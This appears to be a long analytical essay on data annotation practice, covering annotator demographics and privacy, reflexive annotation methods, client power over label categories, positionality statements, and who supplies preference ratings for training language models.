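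*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that detailed information could make annotators re-identifiable and mentions differential privacy as a possible remedy. This technique adds random noise to published statistics to hide whether a particular person took part, but it works badly for small groups. One person can shift the average of ten ratings by up to 0.1. At a common strength of protection (a privacy parameter of 1), the noise needed to hide that person's participation would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is more than the standard error of 0.10 that already made the comparison difficult. For the 90 majority annotators, the noise would have a standard deviation of only about 0.016.

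The developer in the example could publish all 5,000 ratings under random annotator numbers, along with totals for the pool. It could attach gender and age band once every combination of the two has at least five people. It could keep ethnicity and region in the controlled file and publish the gap it measured between the minority and everyone else, with the standard error. Most users would learn what they need from that without seeing anyone's ethnicity.

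### The case for releasing individual labels

The best-known argument for releasing more than the majority label is *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021), which distinguishes four levels of release. According to the paper, most developers publish a single label for each item. Some publish the distribution of votes, which shows which items are contested but not whether the same people dissented each time. Others publish every annotator's labels anonymously, and a few add facts about the annotators.

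To find out what is lost by keeping a single label, they measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority, correcting for chance, on eight tasks from three datasets. When annotators marked comments for disgust, 27 of the 82 had an agreement score below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 people who labelled sentiment also agreed very little with the majority. For the sentiment task, they could also compare social groups. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and politics were not significant.

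"On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets" recommends that dataset developers release annotator-level labels and, "when viable to do so responsibly", annotators' sociodemographic attributes. It also recommends documenting how annotators were recruited, selected and assigned to items.

Their evidence supports the first recommendation better than the second. Scores within each racial group had a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the gap of 0.05 between groups accounts for only about 1% of the variation between annotators. The significance test also looks doubtful, because the published figures imply that it used 2,390 data points. That is more than the number of annotators, so some people may have been counted more than once. Individuals differ much more than the groups do, although part of that difference must be noise, because each sentiment annotator supplied only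 about 40 labels. Users of the dataset can study individual differences using only annotator ID numbers.

Other researchers have since given further reasons to release the numbers. Pandita and colleagues could run their simulations only on the few datasets that identify the same annotator across items, and most evaluations lack this information. *Are we chasing ghosts* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups, reports that a shortage of suitable datasets limited its analysis, because researchers often release only aggregated labels or leave out annotators' attributes.

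Privacy is the main objection to releasing annotators' attributes. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge it with the words "when viable", but don't explain how to decide when release is viable. Their own data shows how hard that decision can be. They left every group with fewer than 50 members out of the comparison, including two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators and one non-binary annotator. These seven people are the easiest to identify in the dataset, and publishing their attributes would not let anyone draw conclusions about their groups. A developer could reasonably merge such small categories before release, but then readers couldn't see that anyone from those groups took part. Listing the groups in the pool totals would show this, but would also reveal that one of the annotators was non-binary.

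Another objection is that users could misuse the attributes. *When the Majority is Wrong* warns that predicting the opinions of demographic groups risks treating each group as having one opinion, and that such predictions are no substitute for hiring people from the group. That risk is a reason to publish the spread within each group beside its average, but it would be a weak reason to withhold the data, since users who have only averages are more likely to treat a group as uniform.

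### Letting annotators withdraw

An annotator who agreed to have her ethnicity published may later change her mind, perhaps because she has moved to a country where it puts her at risk. The developer can't find her answers to remove them if, as in Díaz and colleagues' example, it protected privacy by deleting the key that linked annotators to their answers. To allow removal without a key, it could give each annotator a random code when she finishes and store the code beside her answers. She could then ask for their removal by quoting the code, and the developer wouldn't have to keep a list of names. However, people lose codes, and anyone who sees hers could find her answers or have them removed.

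Before release, an annotator can withdraw easily and with little effect on the analysis. If one of the ten minority annotators leaves, the standard error rises from 0.100 to 0.105. After release, the developer can delete her answers from its own copy but not from copies others have downloaded. A corrected version may even draw attention to her, because anyone who compares it with the old one can see which annotator is missing. Her departure may also leave four people in a cell that had five, so the developer has to check the whole table again.

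The consent form should therefore give a date after which annotators can no longer fully withdraw. A delay of a month or two between the end of the labelling and the release would be a small burden on the developer and would give annotators time to reconsider. Controlled access also helps, because the developer knows who has the file and can require them to delete a person's records, although it cannot reliably check that they did.

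## What a demographic form misses

A developer could take every step described above and still not know why an annotator called a comment offensive. The annotator's form lists her age, gender and ethnicity in categories that someone else chose. She filled it in once, so it doesn't show which of these facts, if any, affected how she read a particular comment. Some researchers therefore ask annotators to connect their experience to their labels as they work. Others object that studying annotators distracts from the clients and researchers who choose the categories and write the instructions.

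### Asking about attitudes and experience

The easiest improvement is to put better questions on the form. In the study by Sap and colleagues, annotators' beliefs about race predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts far better than their own race did, and a short questionnaire can record such beliefs. A developer can also ask about relevant experience. In *Activating the Annotator*, annotators state whether they know the topic from direct personal experience, from closeness to an affected community, from work or study, or only as interested observers. They also say how long they have had that connection and briefly describe it.

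In one study, people's demographic categories didn't always match the experience they reported. For posts about religion, the researchers used Prolific's filters to find 12 people who were Christian or non-religious and lived in the country of their birth, because they expected such people to lack relevant experience. Five of the 12 said they had direct personal experience of the topic. The filter and the answers can both be right, since the researchers had minority faiths in mind, but a Christian could reasonably count her own religion as experience.

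In this experiment, relevant experience alone made no significant difference to harm ratings. Even with a good question about experience, the form recorded who had it but not when they used it.

### Reflexive annotating

*Label from Somewhere*, by Anne Arzberger and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, tries out a method that links each judgement to the annotator's position. They call it reflexive annotating, after the practice in which social scientists examine how their own position affects their research. They adapted it from the Social Identity Map, an exercise that Danielle Jacobson and Nida Mustafa designed for researchers. Thirty Prolific workers went through four steps:

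1. They described their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They noted how each of these had helped or hindered them, for example at work or in education.
3. They rated the fairness of two short texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for luxury skincare.
4. They reread each text, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each passage with one or more aspects of their identity, and explained the connection. They could choose from 11 aspects, such as class, religion and native language, or add their own.

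Some answers contain information that a single demographic form could not capture. In the job advertisement, one Black woman tagged a passage about male executives with her gender. In the skincare text, she tagged her ethnicity because she thought the wording treated darker skin as inferior. Her demographic record would be the same for both texts. A non-binary annotator added feminism as a category of their own. One man drew on an experience he had never had, saying he could easily imagine applying for a job and finding that the employer wanted only women.

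Annotators also changed some judgements on reflection. One rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it asked for native English speakers and would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly.

The tags were less informative than the explanations. The same annotator criticised the skincare text because people on low incomes might feel excluded, and she also mentioned gender norms. Her only tag was "gender", so a developer who counted tags would have missed her point about income. Other people wrote very little, and one man wrote only "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision not to invest more effort or emotion, but these annotators could equally have misunderstood the task or been in a hurry.

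In follow-up interviews with five participants, one woman described feeling guilty about the advantages of being white, and one man said that remembering his childhood could be emotional. Annotation work at £9 an hour doesn't normally require people to deal with such feelings.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the method changes a rating. It may also overstate the importance of gender, since the researchers chose texts that raised gender discrimination and asked participants about their gender beforehand. Each person spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts, at a cost of £2.40 per text. Some of that time went on the first two steps, so a longer batch would cost less per text. Even so, Arzberger and colleagues suggest that developers could reserve the method for high-stakes or morally complex decisions.

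### AXLE and the conversation before labelling

AXLE, the method in *Activating the Annotator*, moves the reflection to before the labelling. The researchers reason that people who begin by sorting posts into categories will start applying rules and set their own experience aside. An annotator goes through these steps:

1. She answers the question about her connection to the topic.
2. She reads a short scene, such as a heated town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants.
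3. A language model asks about her own life in relation to the scene, for up to five turns. Its instructions list seven areas to cover without naming them, including class, language, disability and where she grew up. Each question must follow from something she said, and after a very short reply the model asks for a specific memory.
4. The model turns the conversation into a first-person account of at least 120 words. She reads it and can reopen it while she labels.
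5. She rates the harm in ten posts, explains each rating in at least 50 words, and scores how relevant her identity or experience felt.

Sixty people went through all five steps. Another 44 labelled the same posts without the scene, the conversation or the account, and answered the question about their connection to the topic afterwards. The table includes entropy, which measures how widely the labels for a post are spread:

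H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i. On a five-point scale, H is 0 if everyone chooses the same label and 2.32 if all five labels are equally common.

| Measure | With the conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Average relevance to the annotator (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Average entropy of harm labels per post | 2.05 | 1.88 |
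| Krippendorff's alpha, immigration posts | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, religion posts | 0.001 | 0.103 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, gender posts | 0.031 | 0.130 |
| Explanations that drew on the annotator's own position | 50.8% | 20.8% |
| Explanations that relied on the literal wording | 12.5% | 40.8% |

The last two rows come from 240 explanations by 24 of the participants. People the researchers had not expected to have relevant experience mentioned some aspect of their lives in 10% of explanations without the conversation and 48% with it. Often this was not the aspect the researchers had screened for. For example, heterosexual men who rated the posts about gender appealed to their class or the region where they grew up. Some people used their own position to justify a lower harm rating, arguing that the innocent meaning of a phrase was right because they had never come across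 the hostile one.

Of the people who had the conversation, 60% rated immigration posts, compared with 45% of the others, but the gap in harm ratings is still about 0.35 after adjusting for this difference in topics. The evidence for that gap is modest. The p-values were 0.029 for harm and 0.041 for relevance, and neither would be significant at the 95% level after the usual correction for testing two main outcomes.

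AXLE made the median session about eight minutes longer. The researchers suggest that a platform could run the conversation once per worker for each topic and reuse the account, which would spread the extra time over hundreds of labels. The platform would then hold a written record of workers' private lives. In the experiment, several participants disclosed discrimination or an insecure immigration status.

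### Does the conversation reveal a perspective or produce one?

*Activating the Annotator* treats the wider spread of labels as its main evidence that participants were not simply giving the labels the researchers wanted. If participants had learned one "right" reading from the conversation, they should have agreed more.

This inference is weaker than it looks. Suppose 100 people would all rate a post 2 for harm, but the conversation contains a hint that the post is worse than it seems. If half of them follow the hint and change their rating to 3, the entropy of the ratings rises from 0 to 1, although nobody has revealed a hidden perspective.

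The results also differ by topic. For posts about religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same, as would happen if a hint worked on most people. The posts about gender fit the researchers' explanation better. Their average barely moved (2.94 to 2.88), but the entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11, so people must have moved in opposite directions. That result depends on six posts and 12 people in each group. Agreement did not fall for immigration, the topic that more than half of the participants rated. The researchers were still adjusting the conversation rules while this group took part.

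The researchers also compared 12 of the accounts with the conversations, and five contained something that the participant's words did not support. The faults they looked for included added emotion and a reversed tone. An annotator who reopens such an account while labelling may be responding partly to the model's version of her life.

Two of the same 12 people ended all ten of their explanations with an identical sentence, whatever the post was about. This looks more like a display of reflection than a result of it. Another 44% of the explanations had no detectable connection to the account. Of these, 30% drew on the annotator's own position, which was not significantly more than the 21% among people who had no conversation.

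Wylie thinks people achieve a standpoint through effort, and Rose thinks positions take shape partly in the encounter with whoever is asking. On either view, an opinion that someone forms during a conversation can still be her own, so the choice between revealing an opinion and producing one may be too simple. A developer has to decide which kind of opinion it needs. It should collect first reactions if it wants to predict how readers will react as they scroll past a comment, but people advising on a moderation policy should probably have time to reflect.

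Two experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could give the comparison group an equally long conversation about something irrelevant, such as commuting, to check whether any friendly chat has the same effect. They could also ask independent readers to predict, from each transcript alone, which posts that participant would rate more harshly. If the readers succeeded, the content of people's experience would matter, because details of someone's life would not help readers if the conversation worked only as a hint. This matters in practice because, as the researchers acknowledge, a developer could use a method like AXLE to manufacture the labels it wants.

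### The people who choose the categories

The other objection is that researchers have concentrated on annotators' subjectivity when clients and managers largely decide what labels mean. Better information about annotators would not answer this objection, which Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) make in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. In 2019 they observed two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They also conducted 24 interviews, some with managers at other annotation companies and staff at a Berlin firm that buys labelled images.

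In one project, the Sofia company labelled faces for a facial recognition model. The client emailed instructions that listed two sexes, a set of age bands and seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". Nearly all the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, so most could not have found a suitable ethnicity for a photograph of themselves. But Ali, who managed the project, insisted that everything was clear and said no annotator had asked him about it.

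A data statement could truthfully describe these annotators as Middle Eastern refugees. A reader who noticed odd ethnic labels might blame the annotators' background, even though the client had chosen the categories.

In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked a team to count the vehicles at a petrol station and left the categories to them. The annotators and their supervisors debated whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. A quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most, and these guesses guided the labels.

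The annotators Miceli and colleagues studied seldom questioned the labels, which seemed obvious to them. They also assumed that the client, who was paying and knew the product, knew best. The researchers explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose arbitrary categories that people come to accept as natural. An annotator with a doubt asked a reviewer, who could pass the question to a team leader, then a quality analyst, then the client. Annotators rarely settled questions by discussing them with one another.

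In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) found a similar hierarchy on crowdsourcing platforms, with harsher penalties. They analysed 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at a company in Argentina. The requesters' categories often reflected an American viewpoint. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and every example of a "mail truck" belonged to the US Postal Service. One requester wrote that it valued workers' individual opinions, but in the same instructions threatened to ban anyone who gave "low quality responses".

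A Venezuelan worker called Gonzalo gave the example of a post saying "kick the latinos out". He thought a Latino would read it as hateful, but he expected the requester to disagree and mark that answer wrong. His position affected how he read the post, and the threat of losing work could keep that reading out of the dataset. A developer who compared Latino annotators' labels with everyone else's might find no difference and conclude that identity had no effect.

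Disagreements like Gonzalo's may never reach the requester. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, a summary of the same research, reports that the annotation software gives workers no way to send clients feedback. Requesters' assumptions about workers can also affect hiring. According to *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), some requesters have naive or unchallenged ideas about workers' identities and abilities, and rely on improvised qualification tests that disregard workers' expertise.

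The Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* attributes several problems usually called bias to unequal power. The fieldwork shows convincingly that unequal power can cause these problems but does not measure how much of them it explains, since nobody gave the same images to different workers under different instructions. Miceli and colleagues also chose companies where they expected tensions over power to be prominent. Many of the workers they interviewed in Sofia spoke limited English, which may have made their answers sound more compliant than they were. The two studies also seem to describe the same Argentine company, so they are not fully independent.

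In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines cut disagreement between annotators by about three-quarters, while short definitions had no such effect. Whoever writes detailed guidelines can therefore override most of the differences between annotators. Annotators' own views matter more when the requester gives little guidance.

### Positional (il)legibility

The study by Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker connects the two objections. The workers they observed dealt with concepts related to human identity, such as demographic categories and items of clothing, and the workers' own positions affected their decisions. But the researchers describe a wide gap between workers' perspectives and clients' expectations, which they attribute to a "web of positional actors" extending well beyond individual workers.

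Suppose a client in London asks for photographs of "formal dress" and gives no further instructions. A worker in Lagos might collect pictures of flowing robes, and a worker in Manchester pictures of dark suits. Neither has made a mistake, but a client who had suits in mind might reject the pictures of robes.

Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker call their proposed approach "positional (il)legibility", meaning whether a dataset's users can see people's positions in it. They contrast it with "positivist" attempts to reduce bias, which assume a correct answer and treat departures from it as errors. In the invented example, a positivist client would delete the robes. To make the positions legible, the client would instead record where each worker lived and what it had expected "formal dress" to mean.

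In the faces project in Sofia, the client fixed the seven ethnicities but let annotators add five keywords of their own to each image. Readers therefore need a record of the client to understand the ethnic labels and a record of the annotators to understand the keywords.

Miceli and colleagues therefore want a dataset's documentation to answer questions about power:

- Whose product do the annotations serve, and how?
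- Whose reasoning is behind the categories?
- Who resolved disagreements?
- Who decided whether the labels were correct?

They think the client should share responsibility for the answers and keep a copy of the instructions. An annotator cannot document why a client chose seven ethnicities if the client never explained the choice.

### Positionality statements

Dataset creators can also describe themselves in a positionality statement, a short passage in which researchers say what in their background or commitments may have affected their work. In theirs, Miceli and Posada state that they are multiracial, come from different Latin American countries and work as immigrants at institutions in the Global North. They speak Spanish as their first language and trained in sociology and communication. One is a woman and the other a man, and both are cisgender. They grew up in working-class families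 in the same regions as the workers they interviewed, but acknowledge that their present positions give them privileges those workers lack.

Some of these details are more useful than others. The researchers' first language helps to explain how they could interview workers in Spanish, and their family background gives some idea of why they studied working conditions. They do not explain what difference being cisgender made.

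The case for positionality statements is strongest when authors choose categories for people. In a 2020 study of face databases, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues found that database authors presented classifications of race and gender as indisputable and apolitical. They urged authors to address their own role in choosing these classifications, since readers are unlikely to question a choice presented as fact. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2024) adds that the statements can build trust and help researchers avoid imposing dominant perspectives on underrepresented groups.

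The same paper reports that most statements do much less than this. They are often brief lists of identities, and most papers don't discuss how those identities might have affected the research. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025) recommends positionality statements as one part of a larger process, but its own statement has some of the same weakness. It says that the authors are all women of colour with several marginalised identities, and that their experiences shape how they understand the literature, but it doesn't name a judgement that would otherwise have been different. Rose would add that researchers cannot fully know how their position affects their work, so a confident statement may be the least reliable kind.

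Critics of formulaic positionality statements can ask for better ones instead of none. Readers of "We are three white men from Germany" learn who the researchers are but have to guess how that affected the work. "We took our ethnic categories from the US census because we planned to sell the model there, and we consulted nobody elsewhere" is more useful because it shows readers which labels to distrust. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) similarly recommends that researchers studying bias in language technology define the type of bias they are studying and explain how it relates to other types. Those who cannot work directly with the people affected should also write a "data biography" recording who owns the data, who collected it, and when, where, why and how they did so.

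Positionality statements can also expose the people who write them. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) warns that disclosing an identity may disproportionately harm marginalised researchers. Its authors argue that a statement need not list identities. In their own, they say that they have experienced marginalisation in several ways and approach research from a critical perspective, but they don't give their race or sexual orientation. In *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (2024), the authors disclose that at least one of them is neurodivergent, without saying who. They say they don't expect neurodivergent researchers to "out" themselves in every publication for the sake of transparency.

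Peer review adds another risk, because reviewers are often not supposed to know who wrote a paper. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) points out that authors may reveal who they are by disclosing attributes that few others share. Arzberger and colleagues avoided this by leaving their statement out of the anonymous submission and adding it later.

Readers may also judge the work by its authors' identity. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* notes that the position readers attribute to an author can affect how they receive the work. Some may discount a dataset about racism because its authors are white, or because they are Black. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* warns of the opposite mistake, "misguided deference", in which readers take one author's view as that of a whole marginalised group. A year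 earlier, *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* had stressed that a positionality statement provides context and does not confer legitimacy, which is good advice, though readers may not follow it.

All these criticisms apply less to a statement about decisions than to a list of identities, but commercial secrecy can still prevent such a statement. In another of the Sofia projects, annotators outlined damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client, which considered its labels a competitive advantage and asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish the details. The annotation company's founder had only a vague idea of what the client planned to build, and Ali, who briefed the annotators and checked their work, had no idea.

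## Who rates the outputs of language models

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare their models' answers, and use the results to train the models. Between 2020 and 2022, several companies published figures on who some of these people were. They have since disclosed much less, so public datasets designed to record details about their annotators now provide better evidence. Models also do a growing share of the rating, and details such as age and nationality don't apply to them.

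### How a rating reaches the model

Judgements of which output is better are called preference data. Developers usually use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

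Reward models typically use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer X to answer Y:

P(X preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and annotators compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. In group A, 30% of people prefer the blunt answer, and in group B 80% do.

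| Pool | Prefer the blunt answer | Score of X minus score of Y | Answer the model learns to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% from A, 20% from B | 40% | −0.41 | Gentle |
| Half from each | 55% | +0.20 | Blunt |

A standard reward model receives the request and the answers, but not the annotators' identities. The make-up of the annotator pool therefore affects the scores but cannot be determined from them.

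The last step can turn a narrow majority preference into an answer the model gives almost every time. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, and a parameter β sets the size of the penalty. If both answers were equally likely at the start, perfect optimisation would make X more likely than Y by a factor of e^(difference/β). OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a β of 0.02 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. At that value, a difference of 0.20 would give a factor of over 20,000. Real training stops far short of that, but users could still see the blunt answer much more often than 55% of the time.

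Some developers skip the reward model. Chalkidis (2025) reports in *Decoding Alignment* that Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model itself to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In theory, this leads to the same optimum as training with a reward model, so the annotators matter just as much.

Annotators can also influence what the model is trained on. In early projects at Anthropic and Meta, they wrote the requests and judged the answers. At OpenAI, each annotator ranked four to nine answers to a request. Ranking nine answers without ties produces 36 comparisons, all based on one person's judgement.

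### What companies disclosed up to 2022

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports the results of an optional survey of 21 annotators, who were more likely to be White and American. The researchers argued that where people might disagree about how a model should behave, the annotators should include members of the groups the model will affect.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and surveyed them anonymously; 19 responded. The published percentages imply that 14 of the 19 were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. Four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American. Seven others each came from a different country.

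The figures on ethnicity are harder to interpret. Ten people identified as Southeast Asian, although only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality. The published list has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi annotators probably chose the nearest one. Chalkidis cites the 53% who identified as Southeast Asian as the share of annotators based in Southeast Asia, which the survey results do not show.

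OpenAI also screened candidates for how often they agreed with its own researchers when comparing answers and flagging sensitive speech, with a flexible cut-off of 75%. It said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The screening probably left a narrower range of views than the list of nationalities suggests.

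The instructions left annotators some discretion, but framed it commercially: in borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They had to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same annotator could prefer different answers at the two stages even if her own views had not changed.

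Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company's researchers let crowdworkers define "helpful" and "harmless" by common sense, but warned them against rewarding invented facts. The researchers also found that agreement was a poor guide to quality, partly because annotators who discussed difficult topics with the model often got lower agreement scores.

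Anthropic surveyed two groups of workers, all in the United States. About 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks, and a larger general group mostly tried to provoke the model into harmful answers.

| | General workers (115 surveyed) | Select workers (28 surveyed) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% |
| White | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 9% (10 people) | 4% (1 person) |
| Aged 25–44 | 59% | 82% |
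| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% |

The survey also covered sexual orientation and disability, but the published results include nothing on politics or religion. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can link its answers to the annotators' comparisons and check whether, for example, older annotators preferred different outputs.

Both companies' tables count people rather than the comparisons a model learns from. About half of Anthropic's select workers, roughly 15 people, came from Mechanical Turk, and they usually supplied 80–85% of the select group's comparisons each week. They therefore had most of the group's influence, but the table doesn't show which workers they were.

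Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an even more lopsided pool. Its 324 crowdworkers were 79% White, close to the US figure, and 66% had a college degree, about twice the national rate. But about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attempts to provoke the model. A standard formula for the effective number of contributors is

n = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is each person's share of the work. Even if the 50 had all contributed equally, and so had everyone else, the result would be only about 77. If the busiest 50 differed from the rest, a demographic table of all 324 would misdescribe the people behind most of the data.

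Google's paper *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early chatbot, also includes tables on 116 people who judged whether answers were safe. The paper acknowledges that crowdworkers might not reflect the model's users, and that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

### What companies disclose now

Chalkidis examined public documents for six families of language models, up to GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. For OpenAI's models, he found nothing later than the InstructGPT paper about how the company hired or selected annotators. Google said it considered diversity in gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not say whether these included collecting preferences. Meta described testing the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but did not give their number or demographics. Chalkidis found nothing about the annotators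 of Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a short section on crowdworkers. Anthropic lists their tasks as choosing between outputs, evaluating safety and testing the model with hostile requests. It commits to working only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces. The section doesn't mention how many people did the work, where they lived or what their backgrounds were.

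Chalkidis suggests that companies now have less to report about human feedback because their methods have changed little, they have turned to reasoning and new abilities, and models generate much of the training data. He does not rule out secrecy, which Lambert's account of the industry makes plausible. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and buy it from specialist vendors. Even a relatively small contract can cost about $500,000, and the default terms often prohibit the buyer from publishing the data.

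None of this explains why a company couldn't publish anonymous totals. The tables from 2022 each took up less than a page and didn't reveal the annotators' names or answers.

### Datasets that record their annotators

The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links people's backgrounds to their ratings. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a model, then scored the models' answers. Participants differed in what they discussed and which models they preferred, so Kirk and colleagues concluded that developers need to consider carefully who supplies such data.

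Community Alignment, released in 2025 by Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, contains nearly 200,000 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In a related survey of 15,000 people in those countries, the researchers found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models.

When the answers being compared are too similar, they can hide annotators' perspectives even if a developer recruits a varied pool. Suppose someone asks whether to move home to care for a parent, and every answer advises putting their own career first. An annotator who believes that family duty comes first can only pick the best-written answer. An analyst might later find that this annotator agreed with everyone else and conclude that her values made no difference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues addressed this problem by deliberately generating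 answers that differed from one another.

### Whether a rating is a preference

PRISM records who gave each rating, and some people rated the same answer more than once, so researchers can also check whether individuals rate consistently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to argue that many ratings do not express stable preferences. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

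Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to respond. A constructed preference is formed on the spot, so it may change with whatever the person happens to notice. A measurement artefact is caused by the task itself, for example by a confusing question. A genuine preference stays reasonably stable over time and across different wordings. The first two ideas come from decades of research on surveys and decision-making, in which people often changed their answers when researchers repeated or reworded a question.

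The same person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated requests for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

In 44 of the contradictions in PRISM, the request and the answer were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They separated the two types mainly by content, which makes the breakdown less informative. A contradiction about a greeting counted as a non-attitude, and one about whether Kanye West is a good role model counted as a constructed preference.

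PRISM's scoring method could also produce some of the contradictions. Participants first saw answers from several models side by side, so someone might reasonably give the same greeting a high score beside weak alternatives and a low score beside better ones, even if their ranking of the answers never changed. Companies mostly train on comparisons, so their data may be more stable than PRISM's scores.

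When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority label (harmful or not) changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the average by about 6.6 points, half the difference, although the paper presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

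The filtered labels are not necessarily better. An annotator who rates every request between 90 and 100 can never contradict herself by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. A consistency filter may therefore partly select people who find nearly everything harmful, and it could discard a sincere but more lenient view, much as an outlier filter discards a minority one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model.

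The findings weaken the case for treating every disagreement as a difference in social perspective. If two people give different ratings once, either might have answered differently the next day. Annotators' demographics and ideology explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so a developer could not solve the problem of inconsistent ratings by avoiding certain groups.

In large samples, inconsistency in how the same person rates the same item is more likely to hide real group differences than to create false ones. Suppose an attribute has a correlation of 0.40 with people's settled opinions, and two ratings of the same item by the same person have a correlation of 0.50. The attribute's expected correlation with a single rating is then 0.40 × √0.50, or about 0.28. With only a few annotators per group, however, random changes in their ratings can produce a gap between groups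 that disappears when the same people rate the item again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the items, which would let a developer estimate this instability.

Repetition wouldn't detect every problem, because one annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this difference as a fault in the question, but in research on positionality it could equally be a finding. A developer that wants to know which answer is more informative should rewrite the question, while one that wants to know what different people find helpful should keep both interpretations and record who held them.

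### When the annotator is a model

Lambert reports that models now write most of the example answers developers use for training, but have replaced people less consistently as a source of preference data. Academic studies have found that models' preferences work about as well as people's for training, but leading laboratories still pay for human preferences. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of training on models' preferences, a model applies a written list of principles.

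Developers can report how they set up a model, though giving its ethnicity would not be useful. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a model to read NLP papers, and their audit shows what a record of the setup might contain.

| What to record | What the audit reported |
|---|---|
| Exact model and version | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Full prompt | Published, with every permitted answer |
| Decision rules | A rule for each field, and a final checklist for the model |
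| Material the model received | The full text of each paper; some of the other models tested received only extracts |
| Comparison with people | Agreement with reference answers for 72 tasks |

The last row needs as much detail as the others. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted a partial match as agreement when an answer was a list. Their test papers also differed in topic from the full collection they audited. Linguistics was a topic of 24% of the test papers but 4% of the full collection, while open-ended text generation was a topic of 10% of the test papers and 44% of the full collection. Because the researchers reported these facts, readers can judge how far to trust the agreement score.

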